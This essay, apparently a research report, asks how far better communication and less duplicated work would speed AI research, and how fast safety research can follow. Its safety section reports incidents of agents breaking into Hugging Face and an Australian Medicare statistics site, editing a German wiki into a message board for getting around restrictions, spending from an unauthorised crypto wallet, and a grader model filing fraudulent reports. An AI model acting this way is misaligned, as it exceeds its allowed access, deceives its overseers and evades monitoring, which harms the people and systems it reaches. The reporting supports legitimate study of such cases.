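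Suppose a problem has 20 possible approaches. Ten people choosing at random will try about eight different approaches on average. If instead ten copies of a model each have a 50 percent chance of choosing the same favourite and otherwise choose at random, they will try only five or six. The share of attempts that repeat another's approach rises from 20 percent to 45 percent.

These probabilities are made up, but real models can be even more predictable. On one of the problems Ann and colleagues used, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time, so running more copies would have added nothing.

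*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case, in which three agents were rewriting software that reads XML files in another programming language. The agents started from the same code and chose their own next steps. All three added the same feature, which didn't improve any agent's score. The researchers repeated the run twice, and each time the three agents again chose the same feature as one another.

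Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to improve the best published models on 25 scientific tasks. The agents had some preferences of their own but mostly relied on the same standard engineering methods, such as adjusting training settings or making the model larger. They rarely used ideas specific to the scientific problem. Mixing models improved quality in Ann and colleagues' tests, but nearly all of the measured benefit came from one task.

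Some of this sameness comes from how people set the agents up. Zhong and colleagues gave agents extra instructions for developing research ideas and managing experiments. The agents then proposed a wider range of ideas, and the average improvement made by Claude Opus rose from 10.4 percent to 20.1 percent.

Copies of a model probably duplicate each other's work more than people do, but none of these experiments gave both groups the same open problem and counted the repeats, so they don't show how much more. Human researchers' choices are also less varied than random ones, because they share textbooks, supervisors and research fashions.

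### Two features built twice in 13 minutes

Shared notes don't reliably prevent duplication, even when agents announce their plans. Zhang and colleagues examined a run of CORAL, a rival system whose four agents share their attempts and notes but choose their own work. The agents were rewriting the same XML software.

One agent added a check for duplicate names and submitted it. Two minutes later, a second agent submitted almost identical code and got the same score. It had last looked at the shared record before the first agent's submission appeared. Both agents then noticed the overlap, and the first recorded it in the notes.

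Both agents also saw the same feature to build next. The second agent posted a note claiming it so that the others would leave it alone. The first agent had last checked the notes before the claim appeared, and it built the feature too. The second agent finished its own version soon afterwards, and the scores were again identical. The whole sequence took less than 13 minutes.

CORAL's agents had something close to the strong version of sharing, in which teams also reveal their plans. One agent's claim was available at once, but the lag effectively lasted until the other agent looked. Agents could check the notes more often, though every check takes time and computing. They could also reserve a task before starting it. In Park and colleagues' system, the software prevented two agents from reserving the same numbered slot, and each agent then had to choose an approach different from those already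 claimed.

The run contained 290 attempts, and Zhang and colleagues describe only these two duplications in detail. These cases show how duplication can happen despite sharing, but we can't infer from them how common it is.

### Assigning tasks and keeping agents apart

Zhang and colleagues' system avoids this problem by using one agent as an adviser. The adviser reads a summary of every experiment and gives each worker a different task. Each worker sees only its own task, code and test results.

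To measure the effect of the assignments, the researchers kept the adviser running but hid its instructions from the workers. They did this from two starting points on each of two tasks. Hiding the instructions reduced further progress by 10 to 84 percent. The adviser accounted for less than 0.6 percent of the text the system processed, so coordination can take little computation compared with the work it saves.

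Isolation also helped, as workers made less progress in every comparison when they could read the full history and each other's current code. In one long run on a task to make a program faster, the open version finished 20 percent slower than the average of the isolated versions. But these workers were isolated only from each other, and the adviser still passed on useful discoveries, for instance by asking one worker to build on another's improvement.

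With tasks assigned in this way, extra workers caused little waste on the speed task. Zhang and colleagues compared one worker with fifteen, holding the total amount of text processed fixed. The final programs were almost equally fast, but the fifteen workers finished in 14.8 hours, while the single worker took 98.1.

Fifteen workers were 6.6 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a stepping-on-toes exponent of 0.70. Duplication can't explain why the speedup was less than 15-fold, since the fifteen workers got an equally good result from the same total work. They must have lost the time to waiting and other delays. The best number of workers varied across four larger software tasks and was never fifteen, though each result comes from a single run.

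Agents can also share failures without telling each other what to try. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that explore many versions of a program in separate branches. An agent on one branch couldn't see the errors from another, so it often repeated them. In one system, 46 percent of the errors were repeats.

The researchers gave the branches of one agent's search a shared list of commands that had crashed and fixes that had worked. Repeats fell to 7.8 percent of errors, and the share of programs that ran without an error rose from 55 to 79 percent. Over 90 runs on data-analysis competitions, gold-medal scores rose from 22 to 38. Before the change, repeated errors had affected about a fifth of all attempts, far more than the few percent of effort human scientists seem to lose to duplicate discoveries. But a human team, unlike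 the separate branches of this search, would usually remember its own mistakes.

This is compatible with the finding that agents do better after forgetting their failures, because the agents remembered different kinds of information. Au and colleagues' list contained short facts that apply to any approach, such as a command that no longer works. The agents that Tan and colleagues studied kept a full record of their past attempts and arguments, which made them less likely to try anything bold.

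A single company can assign tasks to its agents, but nobody can do that for a whole scientific field. In nearly all of these experiments, the agents had the same owner and goal, so they had no reason to hide their work. Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) warn in *MACC* that large numbers of agents with different owners could repeat each other's work on a huge scale, as competing scientists do. They propose a shared board that rewards agents for posting intermediate results and reproducing those of others, but they have not yet tested it.

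## What this implies for forecasts of AI-accelerated AI research

Inside an AI company, agents can share everything and take their tasks from one owner, but the company hides the results from its rivals. Forecasters of AI-accelerated AI research have focused mostly on how many AI researchers there will be and how fast they will think. Their models also include an assumption about how much those researchers hinder each other's work, and changing that assumption can double the predicted speedup.

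### How AI findings travel

When AI researchers choose to publish, a preprint can reach other teams within days. Those teams can also reuse the result sooner than before. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing published results, and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

Companies keep some of their most useful results to themselves. In April 2025, seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish, with stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, to protect its lead (summarised in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). An excerpt from the article in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic"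 papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company withholds some papers entirely.

One DeepMind researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, in 2017. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind also held back work in which Google's models did worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

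According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that the new process saves researchers from preparing papers they can't release. All of these accounts rely on one newspaper investigation of one company, so they can't show how long the average AI finding stays secret.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a May 2026 report that put open models, which anyone can download, four months behind the best closed ones. That figure is a poor measure of effective lag, because a company can match a rival's performance without learning its method, either by finding a different method or by spending more on computing. It may also hear of the method early and need most of the four months to put it to use.

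Employees who change jobs carry knowledge between companies, and automating research could stop this. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that AI models, unlike human researchers, will presumably not leave a leading company to start a competitor. If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would know the details, and companies might keep their secrets longer than they do now.

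AI has already removed some of the waiting for technical help inside OpenAI. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now post fewer questions in a main channel for asking other teams for technical help. Several teams also held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers apparently ask a coding agent instead, so they get help without waiting for colleagues or interrupting them.

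### What a few months' delay costs

A short delay matters more in AI than in most fields because AI methods improve so quickly. Chan and colleagues use a December 2025 estimate by Anson Ho and others that better software doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that rate, this year's methods need about a sixth of the computing power that last year's needed for the same performance.

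Under the growth formula, removing a lag of *τ* years from a field that grows sixfold a year speeds it up by a factor of 6^*τ*. This assumes that all useful knowledge arrives late. A company knows its own results immediately, so the table also shows the speed-up if only 30 percent of its progress depends on other companies' findings.

| Lag removed | All progress depends on late findings | 30 percent does |
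|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.16 | 1.04 |
| 3 months | 1.57 | 1.12 |
| 4 months | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| 6 months | 2.45 | 1.22 |

The 30 percent is a guess, and even the figures in the last column are probably too high. A researcher with last year's methods needs six times as much computing to train an equally good model, but isn't six times worse at research. If the knowledge that makes researchers productive only doubled each year, removing a three-month lag would speed up research by a factor of 1.05 instead of 1.12.

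Researchers can also switch to other work while they wait. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems. Over the following week, the number of chips used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other models' training onto the freed chips, which made up about 85 percent of the drop. The substitute experiments may have been less valuable.

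Better AI would not by itself bring the gains in the table. An AI that writes a paper in a minute would not shorten a six-month embargo, because the company has chosen to wait. For secret results, the table gives an estimate of what companies would gain by agreeing to share. Results that researchers already post within days have little lag left to remove.

Secrecy also leads companies to repeat each other's work, and nobody seems to have measured how often. Suppose four companies of equal size each spend a fifth of their effort finding the same things. Three of the four efforts are redundant, so 15 percent of their combined research is wasted, and avoiding that waste would speed up progress by a factor of up to 1.18. The 15 percent is several times the waste in structural biology, but it rests on the assumption of one fifth, which is an invented figure.

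A fixed lag slows progress by a larger factor as research gets faster. Suppose AI made software progress eight times as fast, but companies still learned of each other's findings three months late. If the same 30 percent of progress depended on those findings, removing the lag would speed up progress by a factor of 1.41. The factor could never exceed 1.43, because the lag doesn't delay the other 70 percent. A company moving that fast might also have little left to learn from slower rivals.

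Delays inside a company matter for the same reason. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies the loop in which AI helps build better AI, and calls the time each cycle takes the *generation time*. A fixed delay in this loop rules out the growth to infinity described earlier, but Ord shows that progress could still be faster than exponential.

Training a model can take three months or more on its own. Suppose each generation of models takes 180 days, including seven spent writing up results and finding out what other teams have done. Removing those seven days would make the cycle only 1.04 times as fast. If AI later cut the rest of the work to 23 days, removing the same seven would shorten the cycle from 30 days to 23, making it 1.3 times as fast.

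### Where crowding enters the forecast

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, is one of the more detailed forecasts and uses the stepping-on-toes exponent directly. An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Forethought imagines that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while the company's computing power stays fixed.

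In Forethought's simplest calculation, half of software progress comes from researchers' labour and half from the computing power they use for experiments. The labour share, *α*, is therefore 0.5. Thinking faster and adding people have different effects, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast doesn't get in anyone's way, while 30 researchers working side by side do. Only the extra researchers face the crowding penalty *λ*, which Forethought sets at 0.6:

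speed-up = 30^(*αλ*) × 30^*α* = 30^0.3 × 30^0.5

The extra researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. If the researchers never got in each other's way, *λ* would be 1 and the combined speed-up would be 30 times, so perfect coordination would appear to double it.

That doubling is an upper limit, because lag and duplication account for only part of the crowding penalty. Judging by the counts of protein structures, duplication lowers *λ* by about 0.02, or by 0.08 on the rough estimate that includes teams beaten before they deposited anything. Raising *λ* from 0.6 by either amount gives a much smaller gain.

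| What better communication removes | *λ* | Total speed-up | Compared with *λ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 15 | 1.00 |
| Duplication at the counted rate | 0.62 | 16 | 1.03 |
| Duplication at the higher estimate | 0.68 | 17 | 1.15 |
| Half of the whole penalty | 0.80 | 21 | 1.41 |
| The whole penalty | 1.00 | 30 | 1.97 |

Most of the remaining penalty comes from other causes, such as steps that must happen in order.

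Duplication could become much more common with a workforce 30 times as large. In the apple-picking model, 2.5 percent of teams share a problem when there are 0.025 teams per problem. If 30 times as many teams chose at random among the same problems, there would be 0.75 teams per problem, and 30 percent of their effort would be wasted. Sending each team to a different problem would then speed up software progress by a factor of about 1.18. Copies of one model might waste even more effort, since they tend to make the same choices. But a company can assign their tasks, and new findings open up new problems, both of which could reduce duplication.

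Forethought also uses the 2024 interviews mentioned earlier, in which five AI researchers considered the same scenario. Their answers implied that software progress would be 10 times as fast when they estimated the total directly, and 28 times as fast when they estimated each source of improvement separately. Another method, based on how much researchers thought they would slow down with a tenth of their computing power, gave 21 times. Forethought chose a cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easier improvements.

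Its simulations then give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance for more than ten years of progress. In the model, doubling the initial speed makes the whole explosion twice as fast. At eight times today's pace, ending a three-month lag between companies would give a further speed-up by a factor of 1.41, based on the same 30 percent guess. That would shorten a 12-month explosion to about eight and a half months.

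Crowding also affects whether progress keeps accelerating. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but the remaining problems are harder. Each time software quality doubles in Forethought's model, the pace of progress changes by a factor of 2^(*αλ* − *β*), where *β* is 0.25 and measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a *λ* of 0.6, each doubling makes progress about 1.035 times as fast. If heavy duplication pushed *λ* below 0.5, each doubling would slow progress.

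At these values, a small change in crowding makes a noticeable difference over time. After ten doublings, progress would be 1.4 times as fast with a *λ* of 0.6 and 1.9 times as fast with 0.68, ignoring any limit on how good software can get. But this difference depends on AI changing *λ*. If *λ* had always been 0.68 and economists had underestimated it, the same historical data would imply that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and most of the extra acceleration would disappear.

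The choice of *λ* matters even more to Chan and colleagues' forecast. Using a value of 1.40, they calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. With Forethought's value of 0.6, and *β* adjusted to keep the ratio between *λ* and *β* the same, that would take about three years. Neither value comes from a direct measurement of crowding. Chan and colleagues' figure uses the number of published authors to measure research labour, over a period when computing power was also growing quickly.

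### How many researchers can work at once

An exponent such as 0.6 implies that adding researchers always helps, even if the millionth helps very little. Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, try them and learn from the results, probably several times.

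Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up a problem, coordinate and combine their results. A simulator accurate enough to test many factory designs at once would be one example, and software that runs teams of AI agents is another. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer, but automation could reverse that.

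What happens after automation depends on how fast these tools improve.

| Improvement in tools for parallel research | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research effort | The usual forecasts of an explosion still hold |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster, but does not keep accelerating |

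The possible workforce is so large that such a limit could matter soon after full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers on its computing power, if expert-level systems need about as much of it as today's models. If the company could usefully coordinate only 100,000 of the 2 million, the other 95 percent would add nothing. Better communication could then help more than it does in today's much smaller research teams. If it doubled the usable number to 200,000, software progress would be 1.23 times as fast under Forethought's exponents.

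Better communication can't remove the whole limit on research speed. Trammell distinguishes the difficulty of coordinating researchers from the *serial depth* of experiments, the number of computations that must run one after another. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes as long as its chain of computations.

There is a good case that copies of an AI will coordinate better than people. Trammell accepts that automation could bring a large one-time improvement, since new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. Chan and colleagues describe how, in the 2026 Hugging Face break-in, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated on their own through a makeshift message board. This shows that large groups of agents can communicate, but not that they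 divide research efficiently.

AI copies are easy to coordinate because they are similar, but that similarity also makes their ideas less varied. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins would have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He says today's copies are much less varied than people, but he expects companies to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies differently.

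Trammell proposes an experiment that could measure the limit. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group made in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or spend their time coordinating. The researchers would then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how much that size changed. Fixing the time helps separate the effect of crowding from the effect of the problem getting harder, which are mixed together in historical data.

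Existing agent experiments, such as the one with fifteen coordinated workers, provide only limited evidence about a company with millions of agents, which would be far outside the range anyone has tested.

### Computing power and the tasks AI can't do

Extra researchers help little if they have to wait for chips. Forethought assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, for instance because researchers who plan more carefully need to run fewer of them. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

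The *elasticity of substitution* between labour and computing power measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2 percent more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, a large increase in AI labour could keep speeding up research even with fixed computing power, but if it is below 1, computing power eventually limits research effort.

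Two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model gave opposite answers on whether labour can replace computing power in AI research. When they measured computing power directly, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so labour could easily replace it. When they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

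We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

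If computing power is the limit, avoiding duplication becomes more valuable than saving researchers' time. An AI that writes reports and answers colleagues' questions saves only labour, whereas one that stops two teams from running the same experiment also frees chips for another experiment. In the earlier example, 30 percent of an enlarged workforce's effort went to duplication, and avoiding it sped up research by a factor of 1.18, counting only the labour saved. If the duplicates had also wasted 30 percent of the computing power, the factor would be about 1.4.

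Tasks that AI can't do may also limit how much it speeds up research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so weak performance on one holds back the rest. The size of this effect depends on a parameter that nobody has measured well. The examples below use Jones's main illustrative value and assume that machines of all kinds, including laboratory equipment, account for a third of research spending.

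| Change in Jones's model | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| Machines become infinitely good at half of the tasks they do now | 1.44 |
| Machines become infinitely good at all the tasks they do now | 2.25 |
| The same, and they take over 25 percent of human tasks | 4 |
| The same, and they take over 90 percent of human tasks | 225 |

The tasks left to people strongly limit the speed-up. For research to go ten times faster, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks people do now, however good it was at the rest. Jones expects the limits to be weakest in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as software design, and strongest where experiments take up much of the work. AI research involves both, since much of it is programming but many ideas still need large training runs.

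The same model gives an upper limit on the speedup from better communication. If a company spent 10 percent of its research budget on writing, meetings and searching, and AI made all of that free and perfect, research could become 1.23 times as fast. Spending the saved money on other tasks would account for a factor of 1.11, and the rest would come from communication no longer holding back other work. The 10 percent is only an example, and part of the gain comes from saved labour rather than shorter lags or less duplication.

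These limits need not last. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of fields in which progress in one helps the others. It finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. The speed condition matters because a model like Jones's takes the remaining human tasks as given at each moment.

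### What companies have measured so far

AI now does a large share of the work in AI companies, but its effect on progress is much less clear. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its researchers worked, and the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices. Anthropic estimates that the share of research and development its AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 percent to 26 percent in roughly the half year to August.

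An agent's working day isn't equivalent to a person's. Over the past six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was planning. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments, but they also had more computing power, and the company says overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures.

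Jones's model suggests that, under the same assumptions as before, research would be about 1.46 times as fast if AI did 26 percent of researchers' tasks perfectly and for free while the rest of the work stayed the same. The true effect could be smaller, because AI agents cost money and make mistakes, or larger if AI companies can work around the remaining tasks more easily than Jones's main example assumes.

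Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps, but the answers are hard to use. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on such a survey. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

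Even with an accurate figure for employees' productivity, people would still disagree widely about how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that employees would have to work about 40 times as fast, but estimates that about 5 times as fast would be enough.

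Forethought's simple model produces a result closer to the second. If half of AI progress comes from software and the other half continues at its usual pace, software progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. With labour's share at 0.5, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple it. The gap between 5 and 40 is far larger than any plausible correction for publication lag or duplicated discovery.

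### Counting the same gain twice

Some forecasts already include better communication, so multiplying them by a separate estimate of its effect would count it twice. Forethought's 15-fold calculation does not explicitly include it, because a *λ* of 0.6 gives AI researchers roughly the crowding that economists assume for human ones. But the interviews Forethought uses may include it, since a researcher who imagines a company full of fast AI colleagues probably also imagines fewer meetings and quicker answers. AI 2027, a 2025 forecast that Forethought also uses as a source, explicitly includes better choices of experiment and less wasted computing, both of which would reduce duplication.

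Forethought also counts coordination when it estimates how much better AI software could eventually get. It suggests that copies of an AI could exchange information directly as numbers instead of words, and that this might make large teams 3 to 10 times as capable. It lists this alongside better training data and better learning algorithms, and lowers the top of its range because some of these gains may overlap. The factor of 3 to 10 is part of an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, so it can't also be counted as a speed-up on the first day of automation.

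Measurements inside companies also include some of the gain. If an OpenAI researcher gets help from an agent in a minute instead of waiting a day for a colleague, any accurate measure of that researcher's output already includes the saved day. Adding an allowance for reduced communication overhead would count that day twice.

Sharing between companies is easier to add, since Forethought's scenario takes place inside one developer. Under the 30 percent guess, ending a three-month lag between companies would raise Forethought's median from 8 to about 11, because a lag slows research more at that speed than at today's. Raising *λ* to 1 as well would bring the median to about 22, but most of the further increase would come from assuming that experiments no longer have to wait for each other.

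## Whether safety research could keep pace

Safety researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend and to limit the damage when the systems don't, while capabilities researchers try to make the systems better at their tasks. If AI accelerates capabilities research more than safety research, companies will build stronger models while knowing relatively less about how to control them.

Faster communication would arguably help safety research more than capability research. Many safety researchers work outside the companies that build the most advanced, or *frontier*, models. They need to know how those models behave, but the companies release such findings late or not at all. Capability teams inside a company can see each other's results immediately, so ending the delay would help outside safety researchers catch up while giving capability teams little new information.

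### What outsiders can see

Outside researchers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation organisation METR had an AI agent search public documents for cases of agent misbehaviour described in enough detail to use. It found 24, of which 21 came from Anthropic's system cards (the technical documents that companies publish with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared two more cases anonymously. METR notes that public accounts often contain very little information, which makes the incidents hard to grade.

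Outsiders can sometimes find safety problems themselves. In 2026 OpenAI's agents turned a nearly abandoned German programming wiki into a message board for getting around restrictions. Two outside researchers discovered the agents' 15,000 edits by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Researchers can also run their own tests on any model that is on sale or free to download.

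They can do neither with a model that a company uses only internally. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new systems for AI research before anyone outside has access, so they could automate much of that research without outsiders noticing.

### Three generations old, or nine

Suppose companies replace their best models every three months, and a safety study takes nine months to appear. By then, the model it describes is three generations old. If capabilities advance three times as fast and companies replace their models every month, a study that still takes nine months will describe a model nine generations old. To stay only three generations behind, researchers would have to publish within three months.

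Three months between models is realistic. OpenAI was advertising GPT-5.6 Sol as its new model in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra had replaced it as the flagship by mid-October.

Researchers who test AI agents already have trouble keeping pace with new models. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, mainly tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8. In the version dated August 10, they planned to repeat the work with two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had been on general sale for two months.

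An old study can still be useful if newer models behave the same way. When Kirgis and his co-authors repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, they saw nearly all the same failures. A measurement of what a model can do goes out of date much faster than an explanation of why agents cheat. The number of model generations therefore overstates how much knowledge researchers lose, unless the new models work differently.

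### From incident to disclosure

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and test runs, and emailed the agency on September 10. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days later.

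OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

AI could probably shorten the search more easily than the wait that followed. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for such behaviour to all its evaluations and all training by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards. A legal deadline could shorten the wait. A European code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A similar deadline in Australia would have cut the total from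 83 days to 59.

Those European reports go to the authorities, not the public, so outside researchers might still learn nothing. The code also doesn't clearly cover *misalignment* (behaviour a model's developers did not want) when it causes no security breach or measurable harm.

How a company classifies an incident can change the reporting delay by months. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company followed its usual procedure for security incidents. The attack ended on July 13, and Sparke Helmore, an Australian law firm, dates OpenAI's public report to July 21. OpenAI handled the German wiki incident differently. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in publications such as system cards.

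SiliconANGLE reports that the wiki agents made their first successful edit on May 24. Visitors from OpenAI's network appeared on June 21, and the editing stopped the next day. The public learned of the edits in September, after the two researchers had found them. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them says the company refused to answer (Fortune, 2026).

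On September 16 OpenAI introduced a voluntary system for publishing cases of model misalignment, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and released six reports. A month later the total was 19. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the incidents dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later. In one incident, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it on June 26. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in October.

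The table converts these delays into generations of models, using the same assumptions as the example.

| Delay | Days | Generations, at one every three months | Generations, at one a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's public report | 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| End of Hugging Face attack to METR's independent report | 44 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Medicare breach to OpenAI's email | 83 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
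| First wiki edit to press coverage | 106 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Use of the wallet to OpenAI's published report | about 110 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

All of these are much shorter than nine months, but they measure how long it took people to first hear about an incident. Explaining the incident or testing a remedy takes further time.

The delays may be getting shorter. In the most recent case on OpenAI's page, on October 6, an AI model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. The company published the case within ten days. The improvement is hard to judge, though, because an October incident that OpenAI won't discover until December can't be on the page yet.

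Outsiders can investigate an AI incident within weeks when the company cooperates. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26, four weeks after OpenAI agreed to the investigation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's broader evaluations take longer. It assessed several companies in February and March 2026 and published its Frontier Risk Report, which seems to contain the results, on May 19.

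### A yearly report that needed updates

The International AI Safety Report summarises research on AI risks for governments. It has more than 100 experts and the backing of over 30 countries, so it can't move as fast as a small team. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. By October its writers thought it was badly out of date. In January, *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were a recent development with uncertain implications. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, their article in Transformer, describes these models as "background infrastructure" used by millions of people every day.

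In response, the International AI Safety Report added shorter reports on narrower subjects, called Key Updates. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on October 15, 2025. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) dates the second, on managing risks and technical safeguards, to November 25. The next full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February.

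With only the two full editions, a new finding would have waited about six months on average for the next one. The two updates cut this to about three and a half months for findings on the subjects they covered. The updates came close together near the end of the year, and even spacing would have cut the average to about two months.

The authors achieved this mostly by covering less at a time. They also summarise other people's research, so a finding has to wait for its own publication and then for the next report. Other surveys of the field have the same problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several important developments that happened while it was being written or waiting for peer review.

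### Whether capability teams would gain less

Researchers inside a company can share results immediately, but only those they know about. In mid-October, OpenAI published accounts of four incidents from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September.

Knowing about a problem was not always enough to prevent it either. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. In July the company still ran tens of thousands of agents through a shared software store that let them see each other's activity, and the 1,200 mentioned earlier set up their message board there. Either the people who set up the tests did not hear the warning, or they did not think it important enough to change the plan.

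Companies also have their own safety teams, which can see internal results as early as the capability teams can, so the argument for a special benefit applies mainly to outside researchers. The benefit to the whole field depends on how much safety research these researchers do.

The earlier formula for a chain of research steps can be used to estimate the size of this effect roughly. Suppose each step takes six months, and findings from other organisations arrive three months late. Suppose also that outside safety researchers wait for such a finding in half of their steps, while capability teams and safety teams inside companies wait in a tenth of theirs. Removing the lag would make the outside researchers 1.25 times as fast and the company teams 1.05 times as fast. If outsiders do a third of all safety research, safety research as a whole would become about 1.12 times as fast, which is a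 gain of about 6 percent relative to capabilities research.

These figures are invented, but the relative gain stays small under a wide range of assumptions. If teams inside companies waited for outside findings in 30 percent of their steps, for example because rivals kept their methods secret, the gain would fall to 3 percent. Even a 25 percent gain would do little to offset a tripling in the speed of capabilities research.

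Open safety findings can also help companies build stronger systems. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, suggested in September that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because automated graders had rewarded undetected cheating during earlier training. A company that improves its graders in response gets agents that cheat less and learn to do the task they were given. Kirgis and his co-authors identify five ways in which agents fail at research, such as sticking with a dead-end approach. Their list helps people judge how close AI is to automating research, and developers can use it to decide what to fix.

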